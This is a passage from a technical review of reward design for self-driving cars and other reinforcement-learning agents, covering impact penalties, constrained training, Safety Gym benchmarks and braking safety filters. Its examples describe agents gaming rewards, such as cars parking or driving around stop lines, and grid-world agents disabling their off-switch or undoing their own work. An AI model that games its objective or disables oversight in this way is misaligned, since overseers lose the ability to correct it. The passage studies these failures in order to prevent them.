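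| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| *Roach* (many terms) | 34 | 2 |
| *CaRL* (route completion) | 21 | 38 |

With small batches, the detailed reward worked better because it gives the algorithm more guidance. With large batches, the car trained on it stood still on many routes, which earned it the points for position and heading but not those for speed. By the end of training, it had begun to accelerate but could not yet steer.

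Under the simpler reward, a parked car scores 0, and a car that covers a sixth of the route before leaving the road scores up to 17, so even clumsy driving is an improvement. This is possible because the collision penalty is small, which is also why the reward ranks crashing halfway along the route above staying parked.

Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that larger batches make a local optimum harder to escape. An adjustment based on few time steps is noisy, and the noise can accidentally push the policy through the bad stage. Averaging over more steps removes some of that noise. The *Roach* car may also have been held back partly by too little training, because for the same amount of driving, batches four times as large allow only a quarter as many adjustments. The *CaRL* car improved under the same restriction, so the reward clearly mattered too.

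The starting conditions can also keep the car from getting stuck at not driving. On the nuPlan benchmark, Jaeger and colleagues tried a reward that adds up progress, comfort, speed-limit compliance and time to collision. In preliminary tests in CARLA, this type of reward made the car perform worse because it settled into standing still. In nuPlan, each drive starts at the recorded human driver's speed, so the car is already moving. Some of the surrounding traffic also replays recordings and doesn't brake for a stopped car in its path, so standing still can lead to a crash. With this reward and twice as much training, the nuPlan score in reactive traffic rose from 90.6 to 93.1.

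### Does more scale help?

More training can help a great deal when the problem is a local optimum. When Jaeger and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 300 million time steps and the mini-batch from 1,024 to 16,384, the driving score rose from 31 to 64. They changed both at once, so the contribution of each is unknown. They also did not train the *Roach* reward for as long. Their final network had only 2 million parameters, so the result is little evidence about larger networks.

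Longer training only partly corrected the *Roach* car's tendency to wait at green lights. One fully trained policy still slowed from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached a green light and sped up to 5 m/s afterwards. Slowing down may well increase the reward, in which case further training would preserve it.

More training cannot make up for a term missing from the cost function. Sisask and colleagues gave their cars no penalty for driving past a stop sign, because their map of Tartu does not distinguish stop signs from the more common yield signs. They then reviewed 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62%, the car had no other vehicle to give way to and drove on. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the other 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The car had learned from the collision penalty to give way most of the time, but it had not learned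 to obey stop signs.

Sisask and colleagues' cars also avoided red-light penalties by driving around the stop line. Gigaflow, the larger self-play system they tried to reproduce, apparently did better, with a red-light violation rate of 0.04 or less on three CARLA benchmarks. The policy they examined most closely had a rate of at least 2.2, although most of those violations came from a difference in how the simulators count them. As far as they know, Gigaflow modelled and penalised red lights in much the same way.

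Gigaflow's network had about 6 million parameters, ten times as many as theirs, but in preliminary experiments they found that network size made little difference. Their policy trained on 57 years of driving, about 15 million kilometres at an average of 30 km/h, or 1% of Gigaflow's total. Gigaflow also trained on different maps, on which driving around the line may have been harder. The comparison is weak evidence that scale prevents this kind of exploit, but it counts against the idea that larger learners always exploit a reward more.

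More training may also fail to prepare a car for traffic that behaves differently from the traffic it trained in. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* trained policies in traffic made up of copies of themselves. With a simple reward for reaching the goal without crashing or leaving the road, the collision rate in such traffic was close to zero at every stage of training. The policies did much worse among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, and longer training did not close the gap. A more complex reward, with terms for comfort and lane position, widened it.

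Outside driving, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found policies that scored highly but behaved strangely. Two of its authors watched simulated humanoid robots that had learned to walk or crawl, and rated how natural they looked. Of 67 learned policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, and both raters judged all 9 unnatural. Nearly all of the humanoids received the lowest rating for naturalness, so better training had not necessarily made the high scorers stranger. But the reward was at fault, since hand-written policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned a similar score. In another task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

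One response is to choose a reward whose optimal policy also gets the best possible benchmark score, so that reaching the highest reward never requires a lower score. Jaeger and colleagues designed the *CaRL* reward this way. *CLEAR* (2026) uses a reward with the same property to train vision-language-action policies, which are built on models that process images and text. These policies first learn from recorded expert drives, so they can already drive when reinforcement learning begins. *CLEAR* reports the best results so far for such policies trained by reinforcement learning in a driving simulator. It also notes that it is unclear how to design the reward when a benchmark has no single best outcome.

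This approach also depends on what the benchmark measures. CARLA's driving score ignores comfort. The *CaRL* reward penalises discomfort using limits on six measures of motion, but the limits in CARLA are loose. Braking counts as uncomfortable only above 20 m/s², and jerk only above 30 m/s³. In nuPlan, where Jaeger and colleagues took the limits from human driving, the braking limit is about 4 m/s². A car in CARLA could therefore brake at 9 m/s² in front of a pedestrian without a comfort penalty, as long as it took at least 0.3 seconds to reach that level. Braking that hard is close to the limit of tyres on a dry road.

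## Can a vehicle be penalised for its impact on others?

An impact penalty adds a cost for changing the surroundings, whatever the change is, so that the designer doesn't have to list every possible harm. Lindner and colleagues give the general form:

R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ · d(s, b)

Here R_spec is the reward the designer wrote, s is the current state, b is the baseline state, and d is the deviation measure, which gives the distance between s and b. The designer has to choose b, d and the penalty weight λ. The difficulties with λ described earlier, including sudden switches between behaviours, also apply.

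### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the vehicle's starting state. This works where nothing else moves, but on a road other people change things all the time, and a car could lower its penalty by stopping them. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) produced this behaviour in a grid world where a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer and the agent's task is to reach a square elsewhere. With two of the three deviation measures they tried, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would have changed the world. They call this interference.

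The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can cause offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own work. In another test, the agent earned 50 points for taking a vase off the belt before it fell and broke. The vase is broken in the baseline, so an agent that saves it is penalised at every remaining step. The agent scores higher if it collects the 50 points and then puts the vase back on the belt. Five of the eight penalties that Krakovna and colleagues combined with this baseline produced offsetting. A self-driving tow truck rewarded for clearing a broken-down car from a lane would have the same incentive to push the car back.

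*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalised once, when it makes a change, and cannot recover the penalty by undoing the change. This baseline avoided interference and offsetting in the conveyor-belt tests.

It also removes the incentive to undo harm. Suppose a delivery van stops across a driveway and incurs a penalty for doing so. From then on, doing nothing means staying put, so the van incurs no further penalty for blocking the driveway and gains nothing by leaving.

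### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measure deviation by the options that the agent has closed off. The calculation has three steps:

1. For every state y, find how easily the agent could get there from the current state s. This reachability, R(s; y), is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps on the quickest route. It is 0 if there is no route.
2. Do the same from the baseline state b.
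3. Subtract the first figure from the second, replace negative results with zero, and average over all states.

d(s, b) = average over y of max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Suppose a van can be at either end of a lane with two plastic bollards, each standing or broken. This gives eight states, and with γ = 1 the van can initially reach all of them. If it breaks one bollard, it can reach only the four states in which that bollard is broken, so the penalty is 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only two, and the penalty is 0.75. A simpler measure, based only on whether the van can still reach the baseline, gives a penalty of 1 in both cases, so breaking the second bollard adds no further penalty.

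In a grid-world test of this difference, the agent had to push a box out of its way, by either a shorter or a longer route. Both pushes were irreversible, but the shorter route left the box stuck in a corner. With the simpler measure the agent always took the shorter route, and with relative reachability it took the longer one.

Relative reachability still undercounts repeated harm. In the lane example, each further bollard adds half as much to the penalty as the one before, so the tenth adds less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others. This might help, but somebody would have to choose the weights.

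The discount factor causes another problem on the road. A splashed coat might take an hour to dry. With γ = 0.99 per tenth of a second, a state an hour away has a reachability of about 10⁻¹⁵⁷, so the penalty is effectively the same as if the coat stayed wet forever. With γ = 1, there is no penalty for the splash because the coat will eventually dry.

### Attainable utility preservation

Relative reachability compares every state with every other, which is feasible only in very small worlds. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli replaced the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, the agent learns a value Qᵢ(s, a), the best total it could earn on that reward after taking action a in state s. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

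Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, worth 8 and 5 if the agent does nothing. An action that changes them to 8 and 1 has a penalty of 4/13, or 0.31. An action that changes them to 8 and 9 has the same penalty, because the formula counts gains as well as losses.

The method relies on different goals having requirements in common. Breaking a machine makes it harder to earn many rewards, probably including the one the designer should have written. In a test with a crate that could get stuck in a corner, five random reward functions were enough to make the agent avoid the corner.

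Turner and colleagues compared the method with relative reachability in five grid worlds:

| Unwanted behaviour | Attainable utility | Relative reachability | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Avoided | Avoided | Occurred |
| Bumping into a person | Avoided | Avoided | Occurred |
| Disabling the off-switch | Avoided | Occurred | Occurred |
| Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | Avoided | Occurred | Avoided |
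| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |

The two differences in the table come from other design choices. Relative reachability used the inaction baseline, which causes offsetting, and it counted only losses. An agent that disables its off-switch keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, so counting only losses does not penalise this. When Turner and colleagues gave their method either of these features, it failed the corresponding test. They expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and also counted gains.

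### Future tasks

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want something else done in the same place. The agent earns a bonus based on how quickly it could complete a hypothetical next task, which is to reach a randomly drawn goal state after its current task ends.

On its own, this bonus causes interference, since an agent that might later need the sushi has a reason to take it from the customer. The method therefore compares the real agent with a hypothetical one that has done nothing so far and now receives the same new task. If the real agent needs N steps and the idle one N′, the bonus is γ to the power of the larger number. If the idle agent could never finish the task, the bonus is zero whatever the real agent does, so the real agent gains nothing by taking the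 sushi.

For example, if the new task takes the idle agent 10 steps and γ is 0.99, the bonus is at most 0.90. A van that has blocked the way and needs 30 steps gets 0.74, while one that has found a shortcut and needs only 5 still gets 0.90. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this rule removes the incentive to interfere in worlds without randomness, where it gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

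Experiments tested the future-task bonus on the sushi belt, a vase, a box and a puzzle in which the agent could trap boxes while collecting coins. An agent with no bonus caused a side effect in every world except the sushi one. A bonus for being able to return to the start prevented only the broken vase, because the other tasks required irreversible actions anyway. The future-task bonus with the idle agent prevented every side effect and all interference when calculated exactly, but the exact calculation ran out of memory on the puzzle with three boxes. Estimating the bonus with a neural network made it possible to run on that puzzle, but the agent still trapped about one box per episode, compared with three for an agent with no bonus.

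### Tests in larger worlds

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, the grid world from the penalty sweeps described earlier. It has billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier tests. They used a single auxiliary reward. A small network first learned to compress what the agent saw during random exploration into one number, and that number became the reward. They then compared the trained agent with one that used the same learning algorithm and no penalty:

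| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Task reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few fragile cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create patterns, more fragile cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns among randomly spawning cells | 39% | 111% |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

The size of the reduction is uncertain. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects. The agents were also tested in the worlds they had trained in. A plain penalty on changes from the starting state left fewer side effects in two of the tasks where nothing moved by itself. But where cells spawned randomly, the agent with that penalty usually earned no reward.

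More recent versions change parts of the method. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but counts only negative changes. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) raise λ after each bad outcome and lower it after good ones, and they test this on language-model agents that choose among discrete actions. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) penalises a driving policy for deviating from human driving, rather than from a baseline state of the road. No known test applies relative reachability, attainable utility preservation or the future-task method to driving.

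### Delayed effects

If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling at the next step, so the stepwise baseline includes its breaking. A comparison over one step therefore misses the damage.

The off-switch test shows how large the error can be. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 point for every step the agent is switched on, with a discount factor of 0.996, so that staying on forever is worth 250 points. The agent will shut down in two steps unless it disables the switch. Disabling it now is worth 250 points and disabling it one step later 249, so the penalty before scaling is 1 instead of 250. A car that makes ten decisions a second has the same problem all the time. It can make up for not braking in one tenth of a second by braking in the next, so a one-step comparison shows little impact from any of its actions.

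The usual remedy is a rollout, in which the program simulates doing nothing for several more steps after both the action and the inaction, then compares the results. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli simulated nine steps, which would be less than a second for that car. Lindner and colleagues object that the simulated agent cannot finish a manoeuvre, because it does nothing after its first move. It can jump, for example, but not prepare to land. They suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead.

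Rollouts also fail to encourage useful offsetting. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes it. The agent receives the penalty when it opens the door, because the rollout predicts the broken vase. After that, the broken vase is part of the baseline, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. The original inaction baseline still contains an intact vase, which gives the agent a reason to close the door.

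Krakovna and colleagues therefore prefer the original inaction baseline. The designer can stop the agent from undoing the task itself by rewarding it for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues still regard offsetting as unsolved. They argue that a large enough reward of this kind could outweigh later side effects, that many tasks have no finished state, and that the agent would gain a reason to resist being switched off.

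### Doing nothing at 30 m/s

In all these grid worlds, an agent that does nothing stays where it is, but a moving car keeps moving. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s, 45 metres behind another at 25 m/s, and the "do nothing" baseline is to hold speed. Under the baseline, the gap shrinks by 5 metres a second and the car crashes after 9 seconds. If the car instead brakes at 1 m/s² for 5 seconds, it settles 32.5 metres behind the other car. After 9 seconds, it is 32.5 metres from where the baseline would have put it, and a penalty on that distance would count the safe manoeuvre as impact.

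More sophisticated deviation measures also have trouble with this baseline. A crash would prevent the car from achieving almost any goal, so attainable utility preservation, which counts gains as well as losses, gives a large penalty for avoiding one. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it doesn't penalise braking, but it also ignores almost anything else that leaves the car better off than a wreck. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash, so the penalty ignores coffee spilled inside the car.

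Rollouts don't fix the baseline either. If the car brakes at 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second and then holds speed, the simulated crash happens after 9.4 seconds instead of 9.0. Both rollouts end in a crash, so the program measures very little difference between them.

Lindner and colleagues say that researchers still need to work out how to design a safe baseline for continuous control before using impact penalties there. A designer could try at least three alternatives to holding speed.

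| Baseline | What it would penalise | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| A car-following rule | Braking harder than the rule, or cutting in | Any harm that the rule itself causes |
| A planned safe stop | Driving on, if gains count | Any delay shorter than a blocked lane would cause, if only losses count |
| The road without the vehicle | All delay from the vehicle's presence | Driving too close to the car in front, if only delay counts |

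If the baseline is a car-following rule, such as braking at 1 m/s² until the speeds match, the safe manoeuvre above has no penalty. Braking at 4 m/s² is penalised because it forces the driver behind to react. But the baseline itself leaves a gap of only 1.3 seconds, so following that closely is not penalised. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a similar baseline, following the road, but say it is hard to define without reference to the task.

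If the baseline is a planned safe stop, the car might brake at 3 m/s² and come to rest after 10 seconds and 150 metres. This avoids hitting the car in front but leaves a stationary car in a fast lane. If the penalty counts gains to other drivers as well as losses, keeping the traffic moving is an impact. If it counts only losses, the car can hold up the drivers behind it without penalty, as long as they fare no worse than they would behind a stationary car. Where there is a hard shoulder, stopping on it would be a better baseline.

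Removing the autonomous car from the simulation shows how much it delays others. Without it, the next driver would catch up with the slow car directly. With a 5-metre car and its 32.5-metre gap in between, that driver ends up 37.5 metres further back, a delay of 1.5 seconds at 25 m/s. The autonomous car can eliminate this delay only by staying off the road, but it can reduce it by 0.9 seconds by following at 10 metres instead of 32.5, so a penalty on delay alone rewards tailgating.

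The car-following rule seems the most usable of the three in this situation, but it requires the designer to decide in advance what acceptable driving looks like, which is much of the work an impact penalty was supposed to save.

### When small movements change everything

A penalty for affecting others can also discourage driving because small actions can have large consequences later. Suppose a car slows for a pedestrian and reaches a traffic light one second later. The light is green for 30 seconds and red for 30. The car loses nothing if the light is red at both arrival times, and one second if it is green at both. If it turns red during that second, the car loses about 30 seconds, and so do the drivers who would have followed it through.

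There may then be no useful λ, as in the earlier example of a system whose every action has large consequences. Lindner and colleagues say the problem is worst when ordinary actions, such as moving, have these effects. Better prediction also makes the problem worse, because the agent foresees more of the changes it will cause.

Lindner and colleagues favour an idea from Armstrong and Levinstein, comparing probabilities instead of two exact courses of events. Slowing for the pedestrian delays the car at the light by exactly one second when averaged over all possible arrival times. Averaging removes the exaggerated effect of an unlucky arrival but keeps the ordinary delay. Lindner and colleagues knew of no method that had put the idea into practice.

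### Large changes and harmful changes

A car can't determine from the size of a change whether the change is bad. If it pulls over and an ambulance arrives 20 seconds sooner, it has changed the arrival time as much as if it had delayed the ambulance by 20 seconds. The chemical plant described earlier has the same problem with toxic and harmless waste. Lindner and colleagues add that an impact penalty would discourage a system from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

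Counting only losses helps in the ambulance case, but Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli also counted gains because otherwise the agent disables its off-switch. Small changes can also be harmful. A car that passes 30 centimetres from a cyclist may leave everything in the same position as one that passes 1.5 metres away, and the cyclist's fright does not affect which places the car can reach.

A designer can choose auxiliary rewards that represent what people care about, such as a cyclist's comfort, but Lindner and colleagues point out that these rewards are open to the same mistakes as the original one. Attainable utility preservation also measures what the agent could achieve, so, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, it can miss more distant effects that do not change the agent's own prospects. For example, it may miss the delay to a driver stuck behind the car.

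### Courtesy as an impact measure

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, measure impact by what happens to the other driver. They argue that selfish cost functions did little harm when automated cars simply kept out of people's way. Newer planners predict how people will respond, so a car can learn that a driver will brake if it cuts in. Their cost function is

C = C_self + λ_c · max{0, C_H − C_alt}

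C_self covers the car's own safety, speed, comfort and goal. C_H is the other driver's cost given the car's plan, and C_alt is the lowest cost that driver could have achieved in an alternative world. The car is penalised for making the driver worse off than in that world but is not rewarded for making the driver better off. Sun and colleagues considered three alternative worlds, in which the car is absent, does everything it can to help, or carries on as before.

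The choice matters when a human driver wants to turn right and the automated car is coming from the left. Suppose the turn takes the human 4 seconds if the car gives way and 6 if it doesn't, and giving way delays the car by 1.5 seconds.

| Alternative world | Human's cost there | Courtesy cost of going first | When the car gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car absent | 4 | 2 | λ_c above 0.75 |
| Car fully helpful | 4 | 2 | λ_c above 0.75 |
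| Car carries on as before | 6 | 0 | Never |

The simulations by Sun and colleagues followed this pattern. The courteous car slowed for the human under the first two alternatives and went first under the third. The third alternative, in which the car carries on as before, is the hold-speed baseline, so the impact of a car that approaches aggressively can be measured against its own aggressive approach.

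In the other simulations, the courtesy term changed behaviour as follows:

- In a lane change with both cars at 0.85 m/s, the selfish car merged into a small gap and made the human brake. As λ_c rose, the gap grew until the human could keep a steady speed.
- At 0.9 m/s, the courteous car slowed down and merged behind the human instead.
- In a left turn across the human's path, the selfish car turned at once, while the courteous car waited in the middle of the junction.

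The speeds are low because the simulated world was one-tenth of full size. The "human" was a program that minimised a cost function known to the car. Both planned only one second ahead, so their calculations would not include a wave of braking that reached other drivers later.

Sun and colleagues then looked for courtesy in recorded human driving. They fitted a cost function with and without the courtesy term to 100 lane changes on a Californian motorway, and tested both versions on another 53. The version with courtesy produced paths closer to the recorded ones and left more room for the driver behind. This supports the term as a description of how people merge, but it doesn't show that they were being considerate. A driver who leaves a larger gap is also less likely to be hit from behind, and the version without courtesy modelled that risk only as a simple function of distance.

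The method considers one human driver at a time. In the earlier merge example, a car saved 3 seconds by taking a tight gap, which delayed the first driver behind it by 1.7 seconds and all six drivers behind it by a total of 10 seconds. With λ_c = 1, the car merges if it counts only the first driver's delay and waits if it counts all six.

A courtesy term can also leave drivers it doesn't cover worse off. In the last simulation, an obstacle blocked the automated car's lane, a human driver was approaching in the opposite lane, and another car was waiting behind. With a high enough λ_c, the automated car reversed to block the car behind it until the human had passed. The cost function had no courtesy term for the car behind, so delaying it added no penalty. Sun and colleagues say this behaviour may not be practical on real roads.

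## Can hard limits bound side effects?

A hard limit is a condition that the controller must satisfy, so the car cannot break it in exchange for a faster trip. Constrained reinforcement learning brings such limits into training by separating the task from the unwanted effect:

minimise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J is its expected total task cost, and C is the expected total of something unwanted, such as collisions or seconds spent within a metre of a pedestrian. The budget d is the largest value of C the designer will accept.

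OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains constrained reinforcement learning with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine before training, and if the pay is high enough, reckless driving may be the best policy. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training program adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate. Knox and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, taking published crash scores and calculating the crash rates that would be acceptable under them.

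### A penalty weight that changes during training

The adjustable fine is a Lagrange multiplier. The program trains the policy to lower

J(π) + λ·(C(π) − d)

and after each round of training it updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(C(π) − d))

The step size η sets how fast λ rises while the car exceeds the budget and how fast it falls, though never below zero, while the car is under budget. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned penalty for violating the constraint. With η = 0, λ never changes, and the method reduces to an ordinary penalty. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) makes the same observation about training policies to withstand disturbed sensor readings, where designers usually pick a fixed weight by trying several.

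The update needs a measurement of C, which is hard to get for rare events. Suppose the limit is one collision per million kilometres and each round of training covers 100,000 km. A policy exactly at the limit has no collisions in about 90% of rounds, so λ falls slightly after most rounds and jumps after a collision.

### Why the weight oscillates

Suppose a car brakes hard 10 times per 100 km when λ = 0, and the limit is 4. Each unit of λ lowers the optimal number of hard brakes by 1, so the right weight is λ = 6. In each round, the program first updates λ with η = 0.8, and training then moves the car's behaviour a fifth of the way to the optimum for the new λ.

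| Round | Hard braking per 100 km | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 12.9 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 7.8 |
| 12 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| 15 | 5.1 | 4.6 |

The weight λ keeps rising while the car exceeds the limit, so it peaks at more than twice the right value just as the car first complies. The car then becomes far too cautious, λ falls too low, and the car breaks the limit again. These swings shrink over time. A smaller step of η = 0.05 prevents them, but after 40 rounds the car still brakes hard about 4.6 times per 100 km.

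In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) show that the standard update is integral control, because λ adds up all past violations. The resulting equation has the same form as the one for the damped spring in the stop-line example. They add a proportional term, which responds to the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the violation is changing. If the penalty in the hard-braking example also includes twice the current excess over the limit, the number of hard-braking events reaches 4.0 after three rounds, dips to 3.6 and then settles at 4.

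Damping does not help if the car has to choose between distinct manoeuvres. In the cyclist example, a limit on the average would keep λ near 10, where the fast pass and the wait have equal cost, and the car could keep switching between them.

### Safety Gym and its successors

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes the first experiments in Safety Gym. A simulated robot had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding dangerous areas, fragile objects and moving obstacles. Three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty gave 18 environments. Each episode lasted 1,000 time steps, and the limit was an average of 25 steps with an unsafe contact per episode.

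They compared two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with versions that used a Lagrange multiplier. They also tested Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which recalculates its penalty weight from scratch at every update. The table gives averages relative to standard PPO, which has no limit, so standard PPO scores 1 in every column.

| Method | Task reward | Excess over the limit | Unsafe contact during training |
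|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The multiplier kept the robots close to the limit but eliminated most of their reward. For the four-legged robot, the reward fell to 0 with PPO and to about 5% with TRPO, although both algorithms could teach it to walk without a limit. A robot that makes no progress can easily meet the limit, as can a parked car. Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and trained each one only three times per environment, and they caution that the results may not show each algorithm at its best.

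Later methods have improved the trade-off, but none has removed it. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared seven methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. They trained each method ten times per task and level, for 500 million steps, again with a limit of 25. A method counted as safe on a task if its average was below the limit, and the safe method with the highest reward won.

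| Method | Safe | Wins out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 12% | 2 |
| PPO with unsafe contact subtracted from the reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPO with multiplier | 96% | 2 |
| PPO with the damped multiplier of Stooke and colleagues | 79% | 1 |
| FOCOPS, which restricts each policy update | 83% | 6 |
| P3O, which raises a penalty when the policy breaks the limit | 71% | 8 |

The plain multiplier was the safest method but rarely achieved a high reward. Damping made it less cautious, which raised the reward somewhat but led to more violations of the limit. The simple subtraction did poorly partly because it doesn't take the limit of 25 into account. The ranking by reward can also change with settings unrelated to safety. In one box-pushing task, changing a general PPO setting raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake FOCOPS.

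Tomilin and colleagues also trained some methods from camera images. No method learned a useful policy from images on five of the eight tasks, and the limit became harder to meet on the other three. These results matter for cars that drive mainly by camera, although none of the tasks involves traffic.

### Limits or fixed penalties?

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that machine-learning researchers should use constraints instead of fixed penalties whenever a requirement is not negotiable. One reason they give is that there may be no fixed weight that selects the solution the designer wants, as with the slow pass. They show that this can also happen when the options form a smooth curve. Suppose x ranges from 0 to π/2, the task cost is cos x, and sin x must not exceed 0.5. The best permitted choice is x = π/6. But for any weight c, the sum cos x + c·sin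 x is lowest at one of the two ends, so minimizing it either breaks the limit (x = π/2) or gives up the whole task (x = 0).

A multiplier with the plain update does not converge on this problem either, because at every value of λ the sum is still smallest at one end of the range. Ramirez and colleagues found the right answer at every limit they tested, but only with strong enough damping.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that weights take a lot of work to tune. In one test, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to a certain class. They tried 20 fixed weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or below, and the other six pushed it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 of them brought the average to 70%. At that level the classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the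 closest fixed weight that met the requirement. They concede that a finer search might find a suitable weight. The multiplier added about 5% to the running time, much less than a second training run would.

They also argue that hard limits make companies easier to hold accountable. Anyone who reads the specification can see that a company has relaxed a minimum passing distance from 1.5 metres to 1.2. Lowering a penalty weight from 12 to 9 may have the same effect on cyclists, but it looks like routine tuning.

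Ramirez and colleagues respond to the objections that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and that a policy that meets a limit in training may break it in new situations. They reply that instability is a reason to improve the methods, and that penalties can also fail in new situations. They accept the more basic objection that some quantities are preferences with no clear threshold. Speed through a puddle is one example, and a penalty that grows with speed describes it better than a limit does. Their experiments support the general argument but involve classification and network size instead of driving, so they do not show how well constraints work on a road.

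### Limits on an average and limits at every moment

Safety Gym limits unsafe steps to an average of 25 per episode. A robot can meet this limit by touching obstacles for 25 steps in every episode, or by staying safe in 39 episodes out of 40 and touching obstacles for all 1,000 steps of the other. Ray and colleagues list alternatives that restrict bad episodes more directly. This table applies them to the time a car spends within a metre of a pedestrian.

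| Type of limit | Example | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.1 s per trip | 10 s on one trip in 100 |
| Probability | At most 1% of trips above 0.1 s | Any length of time on those trips |
| Average of the worst cases | 1 s over the worst 1% of trips | 10 s on one trip in 1,000 |
| Every moment | Never within a metre | Nothing, if the predictions are right |

A pedestrian is more likely to care about the last type. A learned policy cannot guarantee it alone, because training only makes bad actions less likely. Engineers therefore add a safety filter, which checks each action before the car carries it out and changes any that would break the limit.

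### A filter based on braking distance

Suppose an obstacle is 25 metres ahead and the car can brake at 2 m/s², as in the minimum-time example. Its stopping distance is again v²/4 metres, so the highest permitted speed is 10 m/s. If the brakes respond half a second late, the car first travels another 0.5v metres:

0.5v + v²/4 ≤ 25

The highest permitted speed is then −1 + √101, or about 9.05 m/s.

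Suppose there is no delay, the car is 25 metres away at 9.8 m/s, and the learned policy outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second. The car would then be 24.01 metres away at 10.0 m/s, above the 9.80 m/s permitted at that distance, so the filter rejects the action. Holding the speed would put the car 24.02 metres away, where 9.802 m/s is permitted, so a filter that changes the action as little as possible lets the car hold its speed. A tenth of a second later, the car has to brake at almost the full 2 m/s².

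The filter stops the car in time to prevent a collision, but the car brakes suddenly at the last possible moment, with a jerk of about 20 m/s³, and the approach is as frightening as before.

A control barrier function can make the filter act earlier. It is a function h that is positive when the car is safe and zero at the edge of safety. With D as the distance to the obstacle, the braking example gives

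h = D − v²/4

The filter then requires that h never fall faster than αh, where α is a positive number chosen by the designer. The closer the car is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach it. For this h, the highest permitted acceleration is

a = −2 + 2αh/v

At the edge, h is zero and the car must brake at the full 2 m/s². At 8 m/s and 25 metres, h is 9. With α = 0.5 per second, the car must brake at about 0.9 m/s², while with α = 2 it may still accelerate. Both values prevent a collision in the model, but a pedestrian at the obstacle would see one car slow down and the other speed up. The choice of α therefore affects people outside the car much as a penalty weight does, and the guarantee doesn't determine which value to use.

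### Filters for people who move

Other road users move, so a filter has to predict where they could be. A reachable set contains every position that a road user could get to within a given time, under assumed limits on speed and acceleration. The filter rejects a plan if the car would enter that set. The rectangles in Jayaraman and colleagues' crosswalk controller are a simple version of such a set.

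Such filters can be very restrictive. Suppose a pedestrian stands 2 metres from the car's path and might walk into it at 2 m/s, which takes one second. The car brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of half a second. When the pedestrian starts to move, the car must be close enough to get past within a second or far enough away to stop. Ignoring the car's length, this works from every distance only if

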